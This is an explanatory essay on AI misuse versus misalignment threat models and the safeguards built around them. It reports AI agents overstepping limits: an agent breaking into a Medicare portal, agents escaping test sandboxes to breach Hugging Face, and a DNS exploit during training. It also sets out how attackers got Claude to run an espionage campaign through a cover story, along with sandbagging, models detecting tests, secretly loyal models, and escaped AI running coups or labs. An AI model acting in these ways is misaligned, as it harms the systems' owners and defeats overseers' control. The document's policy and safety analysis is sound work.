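People set the aim in both versions of the hospital break-in. The extortionists also chose to break in, whereas the research firm's agent made that choice itself. So even when an AI system is clearly acting on its own, a person may have set its aim.

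### A spy campaign with minutes of supervision

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives a full account of the GTG-1002 campaign, which the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. In September 2025, Anthropic found the group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded.

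The attackers had built software that split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. After a person entered a target, Claude mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit one and reported what it found. A person then approved the attack. Once inside, Claude collected passwords and tested which systems they opened, and people decided whether to use the passwords on the most sensitive systems. Finally, Claude searched the stolen data for anything valuable, and a person approved what to take.

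Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The attackers got around this by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Each small task also looked legitimate on its own.

In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes on that step. Claude then spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. By these figures, people contributed between about 1% and 14% of the working time. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work across the whole campaign.

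The share of the work that someone does is a poor measure of their responsibility. A burglar who gets a locksmith to open a house by claiming to have lost his keys does almost none of the skilled work, but he is still responsible for the burglary. Claude picked many of the methods in the GTG-1002 case, but the people behind it set the aim and approved each move to a more serious stage, and they could have stopped at any approval. Anthropic could also stop them once it noticed, and it banned their accounts over the next ten days. This was misuse, and the human-actor threat model fits it well.

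Outside researchers doubted that the campaign was as remarkable as Anthropic claimed. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), the security specialist Dan Tentler asked why the models complied so readily with the attackers when they frustrate everybody else. Other researchers compared the AI to Metasploit, a hacking toolkit that people have used for decades without making attacks much more severe. The attacks relied on common tools that defenders can already detect, and few succeeded. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that some researchers suspected the claims were a marketing exercise. Anthropic admits that Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

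Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because Anthropic published few technical details. Part of its evidence for autonomy is that the attackers' system made several requests per second at its peak. No one could type that fast, but an ordinary script could send requests at the same rate, so the speed doesn't show how much of the attack people had planned in advance. By April 2026 a newer Claude model had finished the 32-step network attack set by the UK's AI Security Institute, which weakens the more general doubt that models could carry out a long chain of steps with so little help.

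The dispute hardly affects the classification. If the critics are right, people did more of the work than Anthropic says, so GTG-1002 would be an even clearer case of misuse.

### Four hypothetical cases

Suppose a man tells an AI agent to cause as much damage as it can and gives it no other instructions. He sets the aim, but the agent chooses the target, the method and the day. Two days later he regrets the order, but the agent has already copied itself to rented servers and no longer reads his messages, so arresting him would not stop it. The case began as misuse and has become a loss of control. The developer would call the agent misaligned, even though it is still doing what the man first asked.

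**A secretly altered model.** An outsider could bribe a contractor at an AI company to tamper with a model's training so that it obeys anyone who enters a certain phrase. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) call this kind of hidden allegiance a secret loyalty in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They point out that researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents", which hide their goals until they can act on them.

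The altered model looks misaligned to the company, because it behaves well in tests and later pursues something else, but it is working as the outsider intended. The company can stop it only by finding the alteration, and strange behaviour alone won't show whether a saboteur or a flaw in training was responsible. The company needs to know which it was, because after sabotage it has to find the culprit and check every other model that person could have reached, whereas a flaw in training may recur in the next model without anyone tampering with it.

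Davidson and colleagues are mainly concerned with coups by leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials. An AI workforce loyal to one such person could replace the soldiers, civil servants and workers who might refuse to help. An AI company's chief executive could order such a workforce to make the next models secretly loyal to him, and those models could do the same to their successors, until the armed forces depended on secretly loyal models.

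In this case, people set the aim of the coup and AI systems choose many of the steps. The third question is the difficult one, because the people with the authority to switch the systems off are the ones giving the orders. The plotters are also at risk, because a leader who has replaced his staff with AI has few people left to check whether the AI is loyal. If the systems are using him as a figurehead until they no longer need him, they are the ones seizing power.

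In one scenario, an AI system escapes its operators, earns money online and sets up a company. It hires laboratory staff who believe they are developing a vaccine. For six months it trains them and answers their questions, and they produce a dangerous pathogen without knowing what it is for.

This case reverses the roles in GTG-1002. The AI sets the aim, people do most of the work, and a cover story keeps them from objecting. Uplift measures how much AI helps people, so it can't measure this danger, for which we would want to know how much people help the AI. Some defences would still work. A supplier that refuses to sell the genetic material for a pathogen stops this company as surely as it stops a cult, but one that checks only whether the customer is a registered company with a plausible purpose might stop neither.

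### The agent that looked up medical spending

The last case is real and closely resembles the invented story of the hospital agent. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending in Australia in June 2026 bypassed restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, and gained access to files without permission. OpenAI said its models had been trying to look up answers on several government websites and "took actions we did not intend". The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

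People had given the agent a lawful aim, and it broke in without being told to. OpenAI and the government could each have stopped it, but neither noticed in time. The government's systems did not detect the intrusion. OpenAI says it learned of the breach only in August, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, and the government did not hear of it until 10 September.

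| Case | Who set the aim | Who chose the harmful step | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 (documented) | People | People approved each stage, and the AI picked many methods | The attackers and Anthropic |
| Order to do damage (hypothetical) | One person | The AI | That person at first, later perhaps nobody |
| Secretly altered model (hypothetical) | An outsider | The outsider or the AI | The developer, if it found the alteration |
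| Coup from inside (hypothetical) | Company or government leaders | Both | Mainly the plotters |
| AI that hires a laboratory (hypothetical) | The AI | The AI, through people it deceives | Suppliers, staff and police |
| Medicare portal (documented) | People, for a lawful purpose | The AI | OpenAI and the government, had they noticed |

A person set the aim in five of the six cases, but people clearly approved the harmful steps in only one, GTG-1002. Labeling a case only by who set the aim, or only by who approved the harmful steps, leaves out much of what happened.

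### Ngo's argument for dropping the distinction

Richard Ngo thinks the labels "misuse" and "misalignment" are no longer useful. In October 2024 he gave a talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, which was based on research he had done at OpenAI and meant as a provocation. He argued that the two are easy to tell apart while AI systems are tools. Once the systems are agents, misusing one mostly means telling it to do something by itself. After that instruction, an agent doing harm on somebody's orders looks much like one doing harm on its own.

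Ngo also argues that anyone who tries hard to prevent misuse will end up doing much of the work needed to prevent misalignment. He gives several parallels:

- Monitoring users for signs of misuse requires much the same equipment as monitoring the behaviour of the AI itself.
- Finding a secret alteration is similar to finding a model that has been hiding its goals. In both cases, some unknown input will cause a drastic change in behaviour.
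- People "jailbreak" a model by writing messages that get it to break its rules. An AI system could do the same to another AI with a message hidden in innocent text.

These parallels are convincing to a point, but the same equipment can be used to monitor different things. As with the hospital agent, monitoring requests alone would not have caught the Medicare break-in.

Ngo also argues that, for policy, the size of an actor matters more than whether it is human. He thinks most of the worst biological weapons probably come from state military programmes, whereas people who worry about these weapons often imagine terrorists using a freely available model, and want to stop companies publishing such models. Keeping models closed does little to stop a state, but it may deprive others of help with their defence. For example, a public laboratory in a small country might use an open model to design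 a vaccine.

Both threats involve people misusing AI to make biological weapons, but they are reasons for opposite policies on open models. A cult could download the same file as the vaccine laboratory, so this doesn't show that companies should publish their models. Classifying both threats as misuse doesn't settle the question, which depends on how much a model helps defenders, how much it helps small attackers, and how likely each kind of attack is.

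The same goes for misalignment. Ngo contrasts a misaligned AI on a server in the Bahamas with one that an AI company has deployed to a million people and one used throughout a major military. A small group of specialists might deal with the AI on the server, while the military case could involve weapons.

Ngo proposes to replace both categories, people misusing AI and AI systems acting on their own, with the *misaligned coalition*, a group of people and AI systems that tries to seize power by illegitimate means. Such a coalition might be a terrorist group or a law-breaking company. It might be unclear whether the people or the AI systems are in charge, but Ngo thinks the answer usually makes no difference to the response. He thinks the coalition's size does matter. People who fear small coalitions worry about AI spreading too widely, while those who fear large ones worry about too few people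 controlling it. Ngo suspects that American political parties could divide along this line, and he wants AI safety to have a way of thinking that covers both fears.

The idea fits the coup and the hired laboratory well, since even the participants may not know who is in charge. It fits the Medicare break-in less well, because neither the agent nor whoever gave it the task was trying to seize power. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a test score, and the man who orders an agent to do damage might not want power either. The word "illegitimate" is also hard to apply when the coalition is a government, since governments usually claim the law is on their side.

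### Krueger's objection that most of the risk is structural

Ngo would merge the two categories, but Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, thinks most of the existential risk fits neither. In his view it is structural, like climate change. Each driver gets the full benefit of a journey and bears only a tiny part of the harm to the climate, which none of them intends. He expects companies to release AI recklessly for the same reason, unless regulation stops them.

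Krueger argues that calling the resulting disaster an accident would excuse developers who should have known better, while calling it misuse would suggest that they wanted it. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but he thinks most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit.

Several people disagreed in the comments on the post. Rohin Shah, later lead author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, pointed out that people do blame companies for accidents, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. He thought the word "structural" was more likely to excuse everyone, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

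Steven Byrnes asked what else to call the difference between an AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on and one that kills everyone because they wanted it to. He found that newcomers often assume he means the second, even after he has repeatedly said he means the first, so the distinction corrects a misunderstanding for them at least.

Rob Bensinger's rule for mixed cases is that if someone tries to become a dictator but cannot control the AI, the result counts as an accident, because the person's wishes did not affect the outcome. The figurehead in the coup would then be a victim of misalignment. A prosecutor would still be right to charge him with plotting a coup, since the rule classifies the technical failure and does not determine who deserves blame.

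The structural objection bears most on the third question. After establishing who could have stopped the harm, one should ask why they didn't. In the Medicare case, the answer depends partly on what OpenAI knew. Its agents had reached the internet from training runs by the end of May, a month before the break-in. If the company already knew this, the break-in was a foreseeable result of carrying on, and in Krueger's words, "A known side-effect is not an accident." A company that stopped its agents to fix the problem would also have lost time to its competitors. An inquiry that asked only whether anyone intended the break-in would miss both what the company knew and the competitive pressure it faced.

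### What intention still decides

Deterring, punishing and refusing service to people all depend on whether a person wanted the harm. When Anthropic discovered GTG-1002, it banned the group's accounts and notified the authorities. Banning the person who asked about Australian medical spending would have been pointless, because another customer's innocent question might have led to the same problem.

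The Australian government's response shows how much the law relies on intention. In November 2026 it accepted all the recommendations of a review into the breach. Reuters reports that it will require AI companies to disclose misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, which is currently voluntary, and will consider changes to criminal law. One option is a separate offence of "failure to prevent", according to *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*, a news story reposted by Head Topics. Presumably a court could then convict a company without proof that anybody there intended the harm. OpenAI is not expected to face a penalty for the June breach, which the prime minister described as minor.

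The distinction is also worth keeping because of the effort an attack requires. Someone using a chatbot to make a weapon has to work for months, asking the right questions, disguising their purpose and solving whatever problems the AI cannot. During that time they may lose interest, quarrel with an accomplice or attract the attention of the police. An autonomous system could keep the effort going itself, as in the case of the hired laboratory. Banning an account would also stop an attacker who depended on it, but might not stop a system with copies elsewhere.

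However, people who delegate more of the work need less persistence. A GTG-1002 operator who spent ten minutes on each review could approve 48 steps in an eight-hour day. That limit is generous, and it doesn't apply to someone who gives a single order to do damage. The argument from effort is therefore strong for chatbots but weakens as agents improve.

Even then, misuse requires someone who wants the harm. GTG-1002 would not have happened if nobody had wished anyone ill, but the Medicare break-in still would have. People forecasting misuse therefore have to estimate how many people would give a harmful order, while those forecasting harm from AI actors have to account for the far larger number of customers who make ordinary requests.

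The distinction is therefore worth keeping for deciding whom to punish or refuse, and for estimating where harm will come from, but it works badly for sorting every incident into one of two categories. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* avoids this problem by letting its categories of misuse, misalignment and concentrated power overlap. The distinction also does not settle whether to publish a model, which depends more on the size and resources of the likely attackers.

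In the first hour after a break-in, the server's owner has to cut the connection and find out what the intruder reached, whether the intruder was a person or an AI system. Later, investigators need to know whether somebody ordered the break-in. If so, the police have a person to look for. If not, other copies of the agent may do the same thing the next time someone asks them a harmless question.

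## Safeguards on models under each threat model

A developer has to choose safeguards without knowing whether the next break-in will come from an extortionist misusing a model or from a model acting on its own after a harmless question. Most of the usual safeguards mainly address one of these dangers, though several help against both.

### Keeping dangerous help from people

The most familiar safeguard is the *trained refusal*. During training, developers give the model many harmful requests and reward it for declining them. Attackers can get around a refusal with a cover story, as the GTG-1002 group did, and anyone who has the model's weights can train the model to stop refusing.

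*Classifiers* are separate programs that read requests, answers or both, and block those that look dangerous. A classifier may block a request even if the user's cover story fools the model. But it has to infer the user's purpose from a few lines of text, and a web server's owner may ask the same question as someone trying to break into it. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned that its safeguards might block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

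With *vetted access*, a company checks who its customers are before giving them a model's strongest abilities. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes a case from November 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model that finds and exploits security flaws, only to a small group of approved customers who do authorised security work.

Classifiers and vetting work only while the developer runs the model on its own servers. *Withholding the weights* from public release and *protecting them against theft* keep these safeguards in place, since anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without them. To prevent theft, developers encrypt the weights and limit which employees can access them.

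Even when a model's weights are secure, others can copy its abilities through its outputs, which is called distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that the copy can acquire the abilities without the safeguards. The model's hidden reasoning is the most valuable material for distillation. In OpenAI's own tests, automated attackers recovered that reasoning 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones.

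### Keeping the model itself in check

*Alignment training* aims to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes methods such as improving the automated graders that score behaviour during training, so that they catch more unsafe actions, and training models to be honest about what they have done.

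OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, is founded on faithfulness to human intent. Faithfulness alone would not prevent misuse, but under the Model Spec, models should also minimise harm. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

*Isolated test environments*, or sandboxes, limit what a model can reach if its training has gone wrong. An agent may have only a few files and tools on a machine with no internet access.

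*Monitoring* means watching what the model does and stepping in. In OpenAI's system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, roughly a fragment of a word. Suspicious cases go to AI reviewers, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If a serious boundary seems to have failed, the system pages staff, who should pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

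*Limits on internal deployment* govern how a company uses its own models internally. They determine which employees may use an unreleased model and whether the model may access the company's source code or messages.

*The power to shut down* is hard to arrange because researchers run many different experiments and keep changing the code. OpenAI's *Control Room*, introduced in November 2026, therefore acts at the point where the model produces output. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each research job receives an identity number, which Control Room checks whenever the job requests output. If a monitor or a person cancels the number, output stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, every job loses permission to continue.

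A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three common arguments: the model is unable to do serious harm, outside controls would stop it, or it is unlikely to try. Developers can no longer rely on the first as models improve. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases, like those used in aviation, an aspiration.

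In the table below, "both" marks a safeguard that does substantial work under each threat model.

| Safeguard | Against people who intend harm | Against the AI itself |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Deny help to users who ask openly | Weak, because a harmless task gives the model nothing to refuse |
| Classifiers (both, if they also read actions) | Catch some requests that the model would accept | Can block a harmful action, but a filter on requests alone would miss it |
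| Vetted access | Keeps strangers away from the strongest abilities | Weak, because an honest customer's task can still go wrong |
| Withholding open weights (both) | Stops users from training the refusals away | Lets the developer keep watching the model and switch it off |
| Protection against theft (both) | Denies attackers a copy without safeguards | The same locks hinder a model from copying itself out |
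| Alignment training | Mixed, because a more faithful model also serves bad users unless it weighs the harm | Makes unwanted actions less likely in the first place |
| Isolated test environments | Weak, because outside users never enter them | Limit the damage if alignment training has failed |
| Monitoring (both) | Links suspicious requests across accounts | Can reveal an agent overstepping before it does serious harm |
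| Limits on internal deployment | Hinder only dishonest employees | Keep an untested model away from code and company systems |
| Power to shut down (both) | Ends an attacker's session on the company's servers | Stops an agent, provided no copy runs elsewhere |
| Safety cases (both, if they cover each danger) | Can show that safeguards withstand determined attackers | Require evidence that the model cannot or will not escape control |

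### At release, or already in training

Safeguards against misuse by outsiders, such as a cult, mostly have to be ready by release day, because outsiders can't misuse a model until they have access to it. Safeguards against an AI system acting on its own are needed earlier, because developers give the system tools and tasks during training, when it can already act.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main policy on severe risks, requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous ability. At "Critical", the higher level, it also requires them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, in addition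 to the monitoring already required in training and tests.

The two threat models also differ in how far the developer can be trusted. Safeguards against misuse give the developer control over everyone else. It holds the weights, reads the requests and decides which customers to trust. That is reasonable if the danger comes from outside, but a misaligned model starts inside the company, where people are in a hurry and stopping loses money. Under that threat model, everyone should be checked, including the developer and the AI systems that do the checking. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, "including defending against other models".

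In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models and safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A six-person Apollo team will spend four months looking for signs that models could secretly work against their developers.

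OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of organisations but noted that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged in September. Evaluators whose access is chosen for each assessment can answer the questions both sides thought of in advance, but with an employee's access they could also investigate something unexpected.

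### Testing what a model can do and what it tends to do

Testers judge the risk of misuse by measuring a model's capabilities, and one success is enough to show that an ability exists. A determined attacker will try many prompts, add tools and remove any safeguards they can, so testers have to do the same. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies commonly say they will test in ways that do not underestimate a model's full capabilities.

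For the AI-actor threat model, testers also need to measure propensity, meaning how likely a model is to act harmfully on its own. One test in which the model behaves well is very little evidence that its propensity is low, especially if the model can detect that it is being tested.

Suppose an agent oversteps in 1% of its real tasks (all the numbers here are invented). If it behaves the same way in tests, a thousand test tasks will almost certainly expose it. Now suppose it recognises 95% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those. The rate that testers see falls to

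0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

or 0.05%. The chance that a thousand tests show no overstep at all is then 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, about 61%. In a million real tasks, the same agent would overstep about 10,000 times. More tests of the same kind help only slowly, whereas halving the share of tests that the agent recognises, to 47.5%, would multiply the observed rate by more than ten.

(A model could also fail a capability test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers then underestimate what it could do for an attacker as well as what it could do by itself.)

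OpenAI tries to make its tests look like ordinary work. Before employees can use a new model outside the sandbox, testers replay recorded sessions from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to see what the new model does. The company also tests how easy a model is to monitor. A model that writes "I will cheat here" in its working notes is easier to catch than one that cheats without writing it down. But this check depends on the notes continuing to reflect what the model does, and training that punishes notes like this could teach a model to stop writing them.

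### Why the breakouts began in cyber tests

The tests behind the 2026 breakouts measured what an attacker could get from a model. Testers have to lower the safeguards for such a test, because they can't measure the hacking skill of a model that refuses every hacking task. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the need for full testing as the reason for the reduced safeguards in July.

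Testing a model with some of its safeguards removed is good practice under the human-actor threat model. Under the AI-actor threat model, it is risky because a model with hacking skills has fewer restraints on its own actions. The testers wanted to find out what a criminal might do with the model, which does not depend on the strength of the sandbox. In July, however, the strength of the sandbox was what mattered. Anthropic's breaches also happened during cybersecurity tests.

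OpenAI's release rules were little help because the model mainly responsible for the July attack was a research model that the company did not plan to release. The rules require safeguards before deployment, so they do not apply to such a model unless it reaches the Critical level.

OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not extended it to every run that used tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* says nobody was monitoring the model that escaped.

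Testers could have avoided this gap. A capability test needs weaker refusals, but they could have kept monitoring on, since a monitor that only observes doesn't change the model's score. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later replayed the July records through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company also believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. Both claims come from OpenAI itself, in hindsight, and a monitor tuned on a known attack may do worse on the next one, though 30 hours is a large margin.

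### One model, four ways to release it

Suppose a company has trained a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected networks. The company can publish the weights, offer the model to the public behind classifiers, limit access to vetted users, or keep the model internal.

| Choice | People misusing it | The model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Highest risk: attackers can remove the refusals, and there is no account to ban | The developer can neither watch it nor stop it, though outsiders can study its faults |
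| Public, with classifiers | Some attackers get through, but the company can detect and ban them | The company can monitor and stop it, but it runs on a huge variety of tasks |
| Vetted users only | Much lower: what remains is mainly stolen accounts and dishonest customers | Fewer runs, but many of them involve hacking tools and real networks |
| Internal only | Lowest: only thieves and insiders can misuse it | The danger remains, close to the company's own code and systems |

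OpenAI has tried three of these approaches. It released Astra publicly with safeguards and limited its most advanced cyber abilities, and it gave GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted customers. The July research model, the one that attacked another company, was internal.

Each step down the table reduces misuse, but the danger from the model acting on its own does not fall in the same way. As another invented example, suppose customers would run 10 million agent tasks a month, the company's own training, tests and staff run another 2 million, and the model does something harmful and unauthorised once in 100,000 tasks. Public release would lead to 120 such events a month. Keeping the model internal would prevent the 100 caused by customers' tasks but leave the other 20.

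Secrecy does help, since 20 events are better than 120. But the internal events may be worse on average, because some involve models that have not finished safety training and others involve models with access to company code. A company that thinks only about misuse might count an unreleased model as safe and put its monitoring elsewhere.

Keeping a model internal also makes it less useful to defenders. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. A company can still use an internal model this way on software it chooses to examine, but a hospital with its own obscure booking system would have to rely on the company thinking to check it.

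### Which thresholds concern people and which concern the AI

The leading companies write such decisions into policies built on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise added safeguards.

| Company | Mainly about people | Mainly about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, because users would seek the help | Self-improvement, because faster AI research could outrun oversight |
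| Anthropic | CB-1 and CB-2, because they measure help to weapon makers | Automation of AI research, in its 2025 policy, because such a model could do great harm if misaligned |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN weapons, cyber attack and harmful manipulation, because users would direct them | Instrumental reasoning, because a model could use it to get round oversight |

Stelling and colleagues examined the 2025 versions of these policies. Anthropic replaced its version in February 2026 but still uses the CB thresholds. OpenAI's framework set one of the few numerical thresholds, which was for self-improvement. A model would meet it if a full generation of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, took a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasted for several months. OpenAI also tracked autonomy in more detail than its competitors, with separate entries for self-replication, sandbagging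 and undermining safeguards.

Google DeepMind was the only company to cover weapons, cyber attacks, manipulation and AI research together. But it called its misalignment thresholds "exploratory and intended for illustration only", and set no level of risk at which it would have to act. Its misuse thresholds had firmer consequences, such as tighter security.

Cyber ability matters under both threat models. In OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Critical means that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find and exploit new flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This ability would help a criminal, and an agent would also need it to break out of a test. OpenAI designed Astra's safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model.

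The policies are also closer to one another than to what the AI-actor threat model would require. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, credits the new framework with covering misalignment during internal deployment, which the earlier version barely did. But the critique finds the proposed safeguards inadequate and notes that the framework does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that they work.

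In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both reserved the right to consider what competitors were doing when setting their own safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer had already released a dangerous ability without protection, its own contribution to the risk would be small. This reasoning works only for misuse, since a terrorist can simply use the competitor's model. It doesn't apply to misalignment, because one company's escaped agent does not make another company's agent safer.

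### Grades for the companies' risk models

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded the policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI came second with 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54%.

One group of criteria covered risk modelling, also known more broadly as threat modelling. Meta scored highest at 41%, followed by xAI at 31%, while the other companies scored between 4% and 29%. Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or causal pathways. xAI listed five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, and in one of Meta's scenarios AI automates an attack on a well-protected company network, for example to demand a ransom. The examples that the study singles out therefore involve people misusing AI. No company published the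 probability or severity of the scenarios in its risk models.

Other parts of the study show the same imbalance. xAI defined the misuse harm it wanted to avoid as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but set no equivalent for loss of control. The best companies scored 40% on safeguards against misuse, and none scored below 10%. The best score for processes meant to give assurance against loss of control was 30%, and the median was 6%.

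The low grades partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation has had decades to develop its methods. The study also graded written promises rather than practice, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly. (SaferAI had helped G42, one of the 12 companies, write its policy, and G42 came third.) OpenAI scored highest for identifying risks, but a few months later it failed to notice its agents attacking another company. A good policy document is therefore weak evidence of safe practice, although the low scores on loss of control did match the weakness this incident exposed.

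### OpenAI's safeguards after July

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. In August it announced that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It was removing shared services like those the agents had exploited, and adding controls so that a single failure would not open a path to the internet.

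OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a system that divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The fullest outside summary is a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Frontier models train without internet access, inside a restricted sandbox, a virtual machine and a network boundary. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break through these barriers. Research needs the strictest isolation partly because the models have not finished their safety training, and partly because the experiments can be very large. In one, OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on a single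 mathematical problem.

Once OpenAI deploys a model internally, employees can use it for ordinary work, where it may reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Isolation offers less protection at this stage, so the company relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring, and watches especially for data leaving the company. Another program checks risky actions by Codex and refers them back to the employee.

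External deployment exposes a model to many more tasks and to some users who want to cause harm. OpenAI therefore also has outsiders test its most capable models. After release, investigators combine evidence from several accounts to look for cyber and biological misuse, copying of the model's abilities, and misbehaviour by the model itself.

The research stage thus focuses almost entirely on the AI-actor threat model, and malicious users become a prominent concern only at the end. A policy aimed at misuse would reverse this order.

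On 20 September, an agent in a training run exploited a fault in DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, to send a question to an outside chatbot. The new system's monitoring caught it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours after that, then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

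Detection was much faster than in July, when the agents were loose for days. But the decision to stop seems to have taken far longer than the 30 minutes that OpenAI's August rule allowed. Control Room, which came later, would have done little to shorten the two and a half hours, because its 35 seconds begin only after someone has decided to stop the job. An automatic stop would help more. Under the November rules, the system halts a job by itself when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

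OpenAI has not yet brought all this together in one policy. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for safety cases. No revised Preparedness Framework seems to have appeared by the end of November, and OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber under the existing levels that month. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, explains how the company meets new legal requirements and leaves the Preparedness Framework in place.

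The new safeguards are therefore mostly company practice, which OpenAI can change with less public notice than a published threshold. Research jobs in which models act as agents already need an approved safety case, but outsiders cannot tell what evidence would make OpenAI reject one.

Around the start of December, OpenAI suggested that leading developers agree on shared capability thresholds and demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Developers would first have to prove that they can monitor what their models do. Such a rule would apply to a model in training even if no customer ever used it. It would also need a test that still works when the model detects that it is being watched.

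## What policy reports and laws count as the danger

OpenAI's proposed rule would cover models in training, the stage at which its own agents had already broken out. Most existing AI laws and government plans were written before that happened, and many of their drafters had a different danger in mind. Few drafters say which danger they mean, so readers often have to infer it from the measures.

### Five questions to put to a proposal

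The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), in *Converging Risks*, suggests five questions that bring out a proposal's assumptions. In short:

1. Who or what is "the relevant actor": people, people working with AI, or AI systems themselves?
2. What arguments, evidence and historical comparisons support the proposal?
3. What kind of risk or opportunity does it focus on?
4. What evidence would strengthen or weaken the case?
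5. Will that evidence arrive early enough to change course, and can anyone speed it up?

Suppose a bill would make AI companies check the identity of anyone who asks a chatbot for laboratory procedures. The danger it addresses is a person using AI to make a biological weapon. The bill's supporters might cite the Tokyo subway attack, and a laboratory trial with newer models could strengthen or weaken their case. But if the trial takes 18 months and a new generation of models appears every six months, the models it tested will be three generations old when it ends.

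Governments that act early may adopt a bad rule, while those that wait may face harm they cannot reverse. The International AI Safety Report 2026 calls this the "evidence dilemma".

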